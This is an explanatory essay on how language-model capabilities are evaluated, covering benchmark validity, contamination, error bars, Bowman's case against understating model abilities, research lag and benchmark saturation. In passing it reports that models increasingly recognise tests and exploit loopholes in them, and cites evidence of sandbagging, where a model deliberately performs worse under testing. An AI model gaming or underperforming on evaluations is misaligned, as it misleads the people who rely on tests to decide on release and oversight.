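# Are deployed language models tested carefully enough? Evaluation practice and the norms for claims about what models can do

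## What a claim about a model's abilities rests on

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers turn such programs into assistants that answer questions, write, and carry out long tasks on a computer. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, models have to be tested because researchers cannot easily predict which tasks they will manage. Buyers use the results to choose a model, and researchers use them to follow the field. Companies and governments also base release decisions partly on these results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was guided by more than 100 experts.

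A model's capability is what it can do when somebody prompts it well and gives it suitable tools, which may be much more than it usually does. A capability claim is a statement that a model can, cannot or soon will be able to do some kind of task. A model's wide use is poor evidence that anyone has checked such claims carefully. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at the companies that build the models, compared AI testing with the testing of cars, aircraft and medicines. They concluded that valid and reliable evaluations did not yet exist for many questions about performance and safety in real use.

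### From a list of bugs to a headline

Suppose a developer announces that "this model can fix software bugs" and, as is typical, bases the claim on a test score. The developer gives the model 500 bug reports from public software projects, along with each project's code. For each report, the model writes a change to the code, called a patch. A program then runs a set of tests on the patched code and records a pass or a fail. The model passes 400 times, so the developer publishes a score of 80%. The announcement generalizes from these 500 reports to software bugs in general.

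A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 of them and broke each into the same four steps: a phenomenon of interest (fixing bugs), a task that stands in for it (the 500 reports), a metric (the share of passes) and a claim. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait like personality directly, so researchers use a questionnaire instead. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes the central job as connecting a hidden construct with a concrete measurement. That connection can fail at any of the four steps.

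A bug becomes a task on the list only if someone described it in writing, someone fixed it and a test exists that can detect the fix. This excludes vague complaints and faults that nobody has tracked down, which may be most of what a working programmer faces. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items solely from datasets that happened to be at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. They illustrate the harm with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't show how well a model handles large ones.

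A claim about a model's abilities also rests on how the benchmark is scored. A patch passes if the tests pass, and tests cover only what their writers thought of. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined this problem on SWE-bench, a benchmark built much like the invented one. Its scoring ran only some of the projects' test files, which inflated the results, and some patches that passed still made the software behave differently from the correct fix. Scoring can also underestimate a model. About a fifth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review required a particular output format, such as a structured data file, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong receives no credit.

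Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. The 500 bugs come from public projects, so their fixes are also public and a model may have seen them. Some benchmark makers add a "canary", a random string that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it, though CSET notes that nobody has established how well this works. Even if the training data contains no copies of the test tasks, it may contain tasks that closely resemble them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that any task precise enough to benchmark is precise enough to train for. A model that had practised on thousands of similar bugs would have learned a real skill, but its score wouldn't show how well that skill carried over to other kinds of bugs.

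Weak elicitation can make a test understate a model's abilities. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, including the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts they give it. Much of it sits in the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. A model that can run the code, read the error and try again will fix more bugs than the same model with one chance to write a patch without running it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim with no account of elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration. In their illustration, if nine separate choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, together they preserve only 63%. They acknowledge that the choices are not independent in practice, so the figure illustrates how small losses add up but is not a measurement.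 Cost also keeps testers from repeating some experiments hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues cite one, in which agents built a compiler, that cost about $20,000.

The model behind the score may also differ from the model people get. The developer may have tested an earlier version, or used a larger reasoning budget than customers have. Academic studies, by contrast, tend to test models that better ones have already overtaken. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Most of those papers didn't state when they ran their tests, so the dates are partly guesswork. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the gap was 3.52 points. That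 number seems safer, although authors who report their dates may be more careful in other ways too. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" rather than about the model tested.

### How much of the score is chance

Even with every link sound, 80% would be an estimate. A different 500 bugs of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of questions, and asks how far the observed score is likely to lie from the score on that larger set. For n independent tasks that a model either passes or fails, with a share s of passes, the standard error is

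SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

With s = 0.8 and n = 500, s(1 − s)/n is 0.16/500 = 0.00032. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or about 3.5 points, so the score is compatible with a true rate from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving that range takes four times as many bugs, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

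The interval for the bug-fixing score assumes that the 500 bugs are independent. If 50 of them come from one project, a model that copes well with that project's code will tend to pass many of them together, so the 500 bugs provide less information than 500 independent ones would. Miller calculated the effect for a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independent questions. If the same factor applied to the bug-fixing score, its interval would widen to roughly 70% to 90%.

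Part of the noise comes from the model, which usually picks its words with some randomness. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a statistics package for evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from which bugs happened to be on the list. Comparing two models properly also requires a calculation based on their differences on each task. Few benchmark makers do any of this. In Bean and colleagues' review, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

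Noise is a particular problem near the top of the scale. If one model fixes 96% of the bugs and another fixes 97%, the gap is smaller than the margin of error on either score, and faults in the tasks may also cause some of the remaining failures. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models, usually because they all score near its practical maximum. Researchers have begun to measure this with a saturation index. The models may be excellent at the tasks, but their next improvement won't show up in the score.

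These calculations don't address the earlier problems. A contaminated benchmark with 50,000 tasks would have a tiny standard error and still mislead. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), a position paper, adds that models are sensitive to wording, context and how they use computing time when answering, which creates uncertainty of a different kind from that caused by a limited number of questions.

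### Why a pass and a failure support different claims

A high score shows that the model, in this setup, produced patches that passed the tests. Before concluding that it can fix bugs, evaluators need to rule out that it recalled the fixes, took a shortcut or passed because the tests were lenient. Success is then strong evidence of ability, and Kapoor and colleagues note that this holds even if the model detected that it was being tested, since it cannot fake having done the job. But a single success in many attempts proves only that the model can do the task, and gives a customer little idea of how often it will succeed in ordinary use.

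A low score can also have causes other than a lack of ability, such as a poor prompt, a missing tool, too little time, a refusal, or a website that blocks automated visitors. Kapoor and colleagues ran into several of these when they had an agent, a model working through a scaffold, build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, with humans intervening five times. Four interventions were needed because of Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold. Only one, when the agent lost track of login details it already had, reflected a weakness of the agent. An automatic benchmark would have had to work around the other four problems or count them as failures. There is also some experimental evidence of "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than elsewhere.

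The claim that a model cannot do something is harder to support than the claim that it can. Suppose the model had fixed none of the 500 bugs. The formula above would then give a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that we know the model's success rate exactly. A model with a true success rate of 0.6% would still fix none of 500 independent bugs about one time in twenty. This calculation covers only chance, and a better scaffold might also change the success rate itself.

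A claim that a model can't do something needs as much support as a claim that it can, because mistakes in both directions do harm. A firm that believes an inflated score may trust its software to a model that breaks it. Someone who reads that models fail at medical diagnosis, when the study tested only one small model without tools, may be unprepared for what current models can do. The language-model researcher Samuel Bowman has argued that understating abilities is itself dangerous.

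### Is the testing good enough?

One answer is that testing lags dangerously behind release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. According to the report, the gap has become harder to close because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the model is public. Models also improve from month to month, while laws take years. The proposed remedy is to test earlier and more thoroughly, and to slow release where the tests aren't ready. But the report acknowledges that no testing before release can anticipate every way a model will fail, so extra time for testing improves safety only to the extent that the tests can reveal those failures.

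Other critics argue that the tests do not measure what people say they measure, so running them sooner would only produce misleading numbers earlier. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. Only about half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with any evidence of their validity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a case in which models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors, including unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, while their benchmark scores stayed close to the originals' scores. Kapoor and colleagues reply that evaluations have always had flaws and need only be a useful proxy for progress. Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics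 problems, supports a middle view. They think it is broadly valid for school mathematics but see a problem when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning. Much of this disagreement seems to be about how far a claim about a model may go beyond the tasks used to test it.

A third camp finds the lag tolerable because developers can release a model in stages and learn what it can do from its use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this policy "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, learns about its abilities and hazards from real use, and applies the lessons to the next one. It might release riskier models only to trusted users or in restricted settings. This approach works only if progress is gradual enough for each system to be a fair guide to the next, and if society can absorb the early harms. OpenAI acknowledges that lessons from earlier models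 are useful but not definitive. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. Drugs are also monitored after release, and Weidinger and colleagues recommend that AI developers do the same with their models. But a drug reaches the public only after staged trials, and its makers must report harms that appear later. Without those two requirements, iterative deployment would be a much weaker safeguard than the comparison with medicine suggests.

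## Bowman's argument that understating abilities is dangerous

Iterative deployment requires learning from a model's real use, which depends on researchers reporting accurately what the model can do. Most norms of scientific caution guard against overstatement. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that many researchers had begun to understate what models can do, and that this was more dangerous than it looked. Bowman was writing for people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software, after several years in which celebrated results had failed to hold up under closer testing. Researchers had become warier of reported successes, but many of them repeated claims about models' failures without checking that the claims were still true.

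Underclaiming means stating or implying that models can do less than they can. Bowman notes that overclaiming is usually about an author's own methods, while underclaiming is often about other people's.

### How a sound result turns into a false claim

SQuAD is a reading test in which a program answers questions about a passage. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang published a simple algorithm that added text to the passages and fooled the best systems of the time, but not human readers. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test, but only 39 and 50 on two altered versions. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on the ordinary test and 69 and 77 on the altered ones, making about half as many errors on the altered passages. Yet researchers went on citing the 2017 result without mentioning which systems had failed. Tal Linzen used it in an award-winning 2020 paper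 to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

The newer model, XLNet, still lost 20 and 12 points when the passages were altered, compared with 42 and 31 for the 2017 system. An author in 2020 could fairly have written that altered passages still lowered good models' scores, though much less than before. Bowman knew of no results on this test from models later than 2019, so the size of the problem in 2021 was unclear.

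Studies of a model's weaknesses take time and often appear when the model already has successors. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a major NLP conference in 2021. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a Google model from autumn 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. A similar check on another conference later that year gave a median of two years, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

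Testing a newer model could lead to a completely different conclusion. On a test of commonsense reasoning built from Winograd schemas, in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have studied with nearly the same code, got 96% right. Bowman accepts that there are good reasons to study an old model, such as reproducing an earlier effect. But someone who surveys the literature will then compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones, and may conclude that the successes weren't real.

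Another of Bowman's cases starts from a philosophical argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They argued in 2020 that training a model to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because text contains only the form of language. Bender (2025) describes their paper as a reaction to widespread claims that language models "understand" language. In its best-known thought experiment, an intelligent octopus has access only to the form of human messages, and therefore learns only patterns in that form.

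Bowman finds this argument convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and a world outside it, which is one mainstream definition among others. But on that definition, the argument implies nothing about how well a model performs tasks that consist entirely of text. If a translation program built a rich internal model of the world from text alone and used it for every sentence, it would still be translating without meaning by Bender and Koller's definition, however good its translations were. The argument also doesn't support strong predictions about models that learn from images or labelled examples as well as text.

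Later authors turned this claim about meaning into a claim about performance. One group cited Bender and Koller as if they had examined particular models and found that these merely exploited biased patterns in the tests. Another cited them to motivate a new training technique, but that technique still used only text, so it could not have answered their argument. Both groups treated an argument about the link between words and the world as one about success at language tasks, which only experiments can settle. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a high score on a translation test as refuting Bender and Koller, when their thesis doesn't imply a low one.

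Bowman's last case concerns tests that people build from a model's own mistakes. Writers interact with a model, look for questions it gets wrong, and use those questions as the test set. The target model then scores zero by construction, and models that resemble it score badly too. A model that errs on 1% of all questions and a model that errs on half of them could both score zero. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman explains that the point applies even to people. Careful readers disagree about borderline sentences, so a test made up only of items on which a particular person disagrees with the majority would give that person 0%. Yet researchers have cited low scores on a test of this kind as evidence that language models ignore negation.

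Bowman does not object to searching for failures. In a podcast episode with the linguist Christopher Potts (2023), Bowman praised measuring how many attempts a person needs before the model makes a confirmed mistake. Unlike a test set made only of failures, this measure also counts the model's successes.

### Two harms

Some researchers may understate a model's abilities in the hope of discouraging companies from deploying harmful software. Bowman thinks this is likely to backfire, because software can be useful to the people who run it and harmful to someone else. Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applications and is happy with the candidates it finds. A researcher then announces that such models understand nothing. Because the employer has seen the model work well, they may ignore the researcher's accurate warning that it discriminates by race.

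This is plausible, but Bowman supports it by reasoning about incentives and cites no documented case of an operator who stopped listening. The argument also applies mainly to people who have already seen the system work. A buyer who has not may well believe the exaggerated warning, in which case the exaggeration works, at least until the buyer tries the product.

The other harm is poor preparation for stronger systems. Many of the largest effects of language technology, such as wide access to good medical advice or sudden mass unemployment, would come only from systems that work well. Technical and policy work on those effects has to begin before the systems arrive, but researchers who believe their models are weak have little reason to begin it. Bowman also summarises arguments that highly capable AI could be catastrophic. One is that a small flaw in what a system has learned about its objective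 could do enormous damage once the system is powerful enough.

Bowman considers none of these arguments conclusive, but the case for accuracy doesn't depend on them. If they are right, NLP researchers should shift effort from building larger models to making models safe. If not, the people who know the models best could correct the mistake and redirect the money funders now spend on it. Either response requires a clear account of what current and plausible near-future systems can and cannot do.

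### The rule for reporting failures

Peer reviewers already police overclaiming, and Bowman's main proposal is that they should demand the same standard of evidence for negative claims. Bowman also called for better benchmarks and forecasts, since people who have repeatedly seen high scores followed by disappointment are being rational when they doubt the next high score. For failures in particular, Bowman offers a rule of thumb. Anyone who describes a model's failure on a test should make clear:

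- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best models in its domain;
- whether somebody set up the test deliberately to trick that model or one like it.

Under this rule, Linzen would have had to add that the systems that failed were from 2017, that newer ones made about half as many errors, and that Jia and Liang had altered the passages to mislead the systems.

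Bowman deliberately omits a matching rule for successes. Developers try to preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and to eliminate failures. If a 2018 model was reported to do something, its successors can probably do it too, but a reported failure may no longer hold. A success may not carry over if contamination produced it, because the model may never have had the ability, or if an update makes a model worse at something its developers weren't checking.

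For current models, the rule should also cover reasoning mode, an optional setting in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Performance can depend heavily on whether the tester switched it on, so an author could follow all three parts of Bowman's rule and still publish a failure that came from weak elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this detail in papers that tested models with reasoning abilities and found it in 2.2% of the abstracts and 21.2% of the full texts.

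### Is hype the cause, and is it the bigger problem?

Bowman presented underclaiming largely as an overreaction to hype. A reader of an online draft doubted this, because academics disparage earlier work even in fields without hype. An author with a new method benefits when the old ones look bad, and other authors copy outdated descriptions from earlier papers. These ordinary motives explain some of Bowman's examples better than hype does. The researchers who cited Bender and Koller to motivate a training technique were trying to improve language models, so they probably weren't trying to dampen enthusiasm for them.

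Bowman replied that covering more of these motives would have taken much more space, and conceded that the hype framing was "a little bit too charitable" to some of the authors. Later data from Gringras and Salahshoor also give the hype explanation little support. If researchers picked weak models to reach discouraging conclusions, negative papers should test models further behind the best available than positive papers do. Across 12,660 papers there was no sign of this. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't rule out selective citation, which several of Bowman's cases involve.

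The two harms remain despite this objection, because a false claim can mislead people whatever its author's motive. But the remedy changes a little, because an appeal to stop fighting hype with exaggeration won't influence someone who wants an old method to look bad. A reviewer who asks how old the comparison model is might.

Bender, the computer scientist Deborah Raji and others have concentrated on the opposite danger. The Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *AI off the Rails* describes a paper they wrote together about benchmarks in its account of one of Bender's talks. According to this account, intense competition for high scores leads people to accept the metrics as normal and ignore the dangers and limits of relying on them. In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023), Bender urged people to worry more about the harm the technology already causes than about a dark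 future. Bender has since described AI companies' warnings about their own products as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Bender objects that such warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

If Bender is right, some of the preparation that Bowman wants is a response to hype. Bowman agrees that hype is real and probably worst in company publicity and the press. Bowman also finds it in the research literature, citing a 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity. But Bowman sees no conflict between opposing hype and opposing underclaiming, because careful evaluation and reporting should reduce both. Bender's word "unsubstantiated" suggests a similar standard, because a claim that models are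 weak can also lack evidence. It is harder to say which error does more damage, because that depends on who believes the claim and what they do next.

Potts pressed Bowman on this point. Strangers write to Potts with alarming plans, and one of them might, for example, want to judge job applicants with a model trained on film reviews. Potts was tempted to tell such people that it could never work, which might understate what some system could do but could prevent real harm. Bowman answered that the paper was about how researchers talk to one another, and that in a case like this they could show rigorously why the plan would go wrong. That answer works well when there is plenty of evidence against a plan, as with the film-review model, but less well when nobody has tested the use, because the accurate reply is then "we don't know", which will probably stop fewer people than a firm "no".

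Bowman and Potts also disagreed in public about whether language models could reason about negation. They worked out that the models did well when the problem was written as a natural story and badly when it resembled a semanticist's exercise. Each was right about a different task, so stating either claim without its conditions would have misled people.

### Has research caught up with the models?

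Bowman's ten papers were too few to establish how far research lags behind the technology, but much larger counts now exist, especially in medicine. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for work on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. For 5,775 papers that named a model in the title or abstract, they measured the time between the release of the newest model named and the paper's publication. The average lag rose from about 4 months to about 18.

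Some of this rise was close to inevitable. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, so studies of it could not yet lag by much, and the lag grows by a month every month for a model that gets no new releases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the average lag would have risen to almost 33 months if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023. Researchers did move to newer models, but only fast enough to offset a little over half of that increase.

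Randomised trials, usually the most trusted evidence in medicine, tested older models than most other research did. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with 3 months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. Trials lagged overall because 62% of them tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families that were still getting new releases, trials lagged no more than other studies. That comparison includes only 22 trials, so the slow pace of trials may still explain part of the overall lag. The count also groups papers that wrote only "ChatGPT" with papers on GPT-3.5, and some of those may have tested a newer model.

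Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch index to measure how much ability studies had missed, which a lag in months doesn't show. Across medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, the gap grew by about 4 points a year, or roughly half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. In more than 200 of the papers they audited from 2025 and early 2026, the best model tested was explicitly named as GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and in several hundred more it was named only as "ChatGPT". The audit can't show how many conclusions a newer model would have overturned.

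Researchers do change models faster than they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and separated papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned it. Use of the models released in 2019 peaked 4.0 years after release, and use of the 2023 models peaked after 1.5 years. The 2023 models had at most three years of data, so a later peak could have been missed, but the trend held when Trišović set minimum ages for the models. Researchers could switch models faster and still lag further behind if new models arrive faster still.

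Measured in months, the lag has probably shrunk since Bowman's paper. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 papers and reports from July 2025 to July 2026 and found that the newest model in each had a median age of 281 days. That figure and the 18 months in medicine are both below the two to three years in Bowman's samples. The comparison is loose because the samples cover different fields and Iacono chose the 40 for variety. Since 2023, however, the lag has grown in months in medicine and in capability across the wider literature.

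Even a lag shorter than the current average in medicine can hide a large change. Iacono cites developers' figures for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5, released about 15 months later, scored 74.9%. The developers used different tools and setups for the two scores.

Reviews can lag even further behind, because they summarise studies that were already out of date. *Systematic Review on Large Language Models in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2025) concluded that ChatGPT "has yet to surpass" surgical residents on their training exams. Most of the studies behind that conclusion dated from early 2023 to mid-2024. One of them had already found that GPT-4 got 61.0% of questions without images right, compared with 37.8% for GPT-3.5. The reviewers did say when the studies took place and that GPT-4o was missing from them. But the sentence about ChatGPT, which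 people are most likely to repeat, gives no version or date.

Some findings remain valid after the models they tested become outdated. Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from "claim currency", meaning how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the technology has changed. Accuracy scores, rankings and statements that AI cannot do something may become outdated with the next release. Findings about whether students trust a chatbot, or how an institution adopts one, may hold for much longer. A claim is also more likely to stay true if it names the model and date, as in "GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024" rather than "language models score 68%".

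The more direct remedy is to run the test again on the new model. Bowman wanted tools that would make it easy to repeat old analyses this way, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can swap the model. Few authors do this yet. Only three of the 40 records in Iacono's audit clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

Repeating a test on the original model is also becoming difficult because companies withdraw old models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in biomedical abstracts. For 42% of these mentions, the developer had already retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it. If a newer model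 succeeds where a retired one failed, readers can't rerun the retired one to find out whether the model improved or the original test was faulty.

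## Saturation in sixty benchmarks, and what a saturated test can still show

Repeating an old test on a new model is informative only if the test can still distinguish between good models, and many well-known tests no longer can. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. That count depends a good deal on how they measured saturation.

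To choose the benchmarks, the team read 61 reports that large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. The team kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. A search of highly cited papers added two more, and a further search filled gaps such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The sample therefore shows the condition of the tests that developers like to report, which may differ from that of benchmarks in general. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years.

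### How the index works

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the maximum achievable in practice, for example if five models all fix 97% of a list of bugs. If the scores are that close but still far from the maximum, such as 40% for all five models, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again after a technical advance, as happened when models began to reason at length or use tools.

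Their saturation index starts from the best score on the leaderboard, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. It divides the gap between them by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here m is the number of tasks counted. If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index from 0.01 up to 0.3 "low", 0.7 or more "high", and 0.9 or more "very high".

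Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of n, the number of tasks in the benchmark, whereas the ordinary formula would use n itself. Suppose the best model scores 80.9% and the fifth best 80.0% on 500 tasks. Then m is about 22.4 and the standard error is about 11.9 percentage points, so the 0.9-point gap gives an R of about 0.08 and an index of 0.99. With the full 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.5 points, R is 0.36 and the index is 0.88. In this example, using n instead of its square root only moves the benchmark from "very high" to "high" saturation.

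They made this choice because their benchmarks range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest would have almost no measured noise, and even a trivial gap between models would make them look unsaturated. But using the square root treats 500 tasks as if they were 22, so the result no longer describes the sampling error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%, and the published index is 0.92. Putting the full 500 into the same formula gives 0.14, which counts as "low". The same change lowers the index for LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 0.77 to almost zero.

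Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this mattered across all 60 benchmarks. The order of the benchmarks barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. Using the full n can only lower an index, so the ordinary formula could not have produced more than 29 highly saturated benchmarks and would probably have produced fewer. The ranking therefore seems trustworthy, but the finding that "nearly half" of the benchmarks are highly saturated depends partly on the square root. Even Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions with an 11.4-point gap between first and fifth, has an R of only 1.23. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as good at separating models, although they require an R of 1.96 to call a difference statistically real.

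Using the full n isn't quite right either. The index treats the models' scores as independent, but the models all answer the same questions, so it usually overstates the noise. Leaderboards rarely publish models' answers to individual questions, so this would be hard to fix for 60 benchmarks at once.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, which is how close the top scores are to the benchmark's ceiling. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead. By that standard the top models are always near the ceiling, so the index measures only how close their scores are to each other. In the example above, the index is 0.99 even though the models fail a fifth of the tasks. LiveBench, a general benchmark, also has an index of 0.99, with top scores of about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated.

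Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted benchmarks by type of task and found the same pattern elsewhere. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index had best scores close to 100%. Most of the writing benchmarks had best scores well below the maximum, but all but one of them still had a high index. Majumdar suggests that no model could reach 100% on such tests, because good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which a prompt doesn't specify. This is plausible, but the index would be the same if models were stuck only temporarily.

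### Which benchmarks saturate

Of the 29 benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7, 14 reached 0.9. Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that saturated benchmarks share. One of their most consistent results was that larger test sets had lower indices. This follows partly from the formula, because a larger test set shrinks the standard error, which lowers the index for any given gap. Larger tests are still useful to benchmark makers because they can detect smaller differences, but the result doesn't show that large tests are harder for models to master.

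Many benchmark makers keep their questions or answers private so that developers can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no detectable difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But their sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, so they could have detected only a very large effect. Private test sets are also meant to protect scores from contamination, and they can do that well even when a test saturates because models have become more capable.

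The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average saturation index was 0.51 for the newer group and 0.60 for the older, a difference that could easily be chance. Akhtar and colleagues put more weight on a regression that considered many properties together, in which age and test size had the most consistent effects. Their sampling may also have hidden some of the effect of age, because a benchmark that saturated years ago and fell out of use would have no current leaderboard and so could not be included.

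Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers, another supposed safeguard, were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the two groups differed too much in age overall for a firm conclusion.

### When saturation is good news

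Saturation can mean that models have learned the task. If five models each solve 99% of a well-made set of school mathematics problems, we can reasonably conclude that good models can do school mathematics. Few people need to know which of the five is best at it. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral and see a problem only when scores converge because the test is too small or too shallow to detect differences that matter.

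GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks from 2018, was a case of the second kind. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, describe how models approached or exceeded human scores on all nine. Yet experts could easily find mistakes, and high-scoring systems sometimes failed dramatically on simple checks of the very skills that the leaderboards were supposed to measure. (The co-author is the Samuel Bowman who warned against underclaiming in the same year.)

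Bowman and Dahl argue that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text. So when a benchmark saturates, somebody should write new questions of the same kind and see whether the models do equally well. If they do, the high scores probably reflect a real skill. If they don't, the benchmark was missing something, or the models had learned its particular questions.

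### Harder tests, fresh questions and planned retirement

The usual response to a saturated benchmark is to build a harder one. SuperGLUE followed GLUE, and in 2019 its organisers asked researchers to submit difficult tasks. They had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT already did as well as a majority vote of paid human annotators. BERT had clear room for improvement on the eight tasks that remained. By 2021, Bowman and Dahl considered all eight effectively saturated.

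*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. It calls a benchmark "already dead" if the best model scores 80% on the day it appears. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, goes further and suggests a "-200%" mindset, in which the questions are so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

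A benchmark made up only of very hard questions would last longer, but at first it would be useless for comparing models. When every model scores zero, the top five are tied, and by Akhtar and colleagues' index the benchmark is already completely saturated. Even a starting score of 1% means only five passes in 500 tasks, which is too few to rank models reliably. Very hard questions are also difficult to check, so some of the failures may be due to errors in the answer key. It seems better to include tasks with a wide range of difficulty, so that some separate today's models and others will separate later ones.

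Another approach is to keep changing the questions. This helps with contamination, since a model can't have seen questions written after its training ended, but it does less about saturation. LiveBench regularly updates its questions and still has one of the highest indices in the study. LiveCodeBench also adds new problems, and its published index is high too, though the square root accounts for most of that. New questions of the same difficulty won't separate models that have all mastered that difficulty, and they make scores harder to compare from year to year. Writing and checking them also takes enough time and money that it's hard to update a benchmark as fast as models improve.

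Sometimes the right response is to stop using the test. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for this in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, because people now tend to keep using benchmarks out of habit. Developers have little reason to drop a test on which their models look good. Switching to a new test also breaks the continuity of the leaderboard and can undermine earlier claims. A benchmark's makers may also oppose retiring it, to protect their work and reputation.

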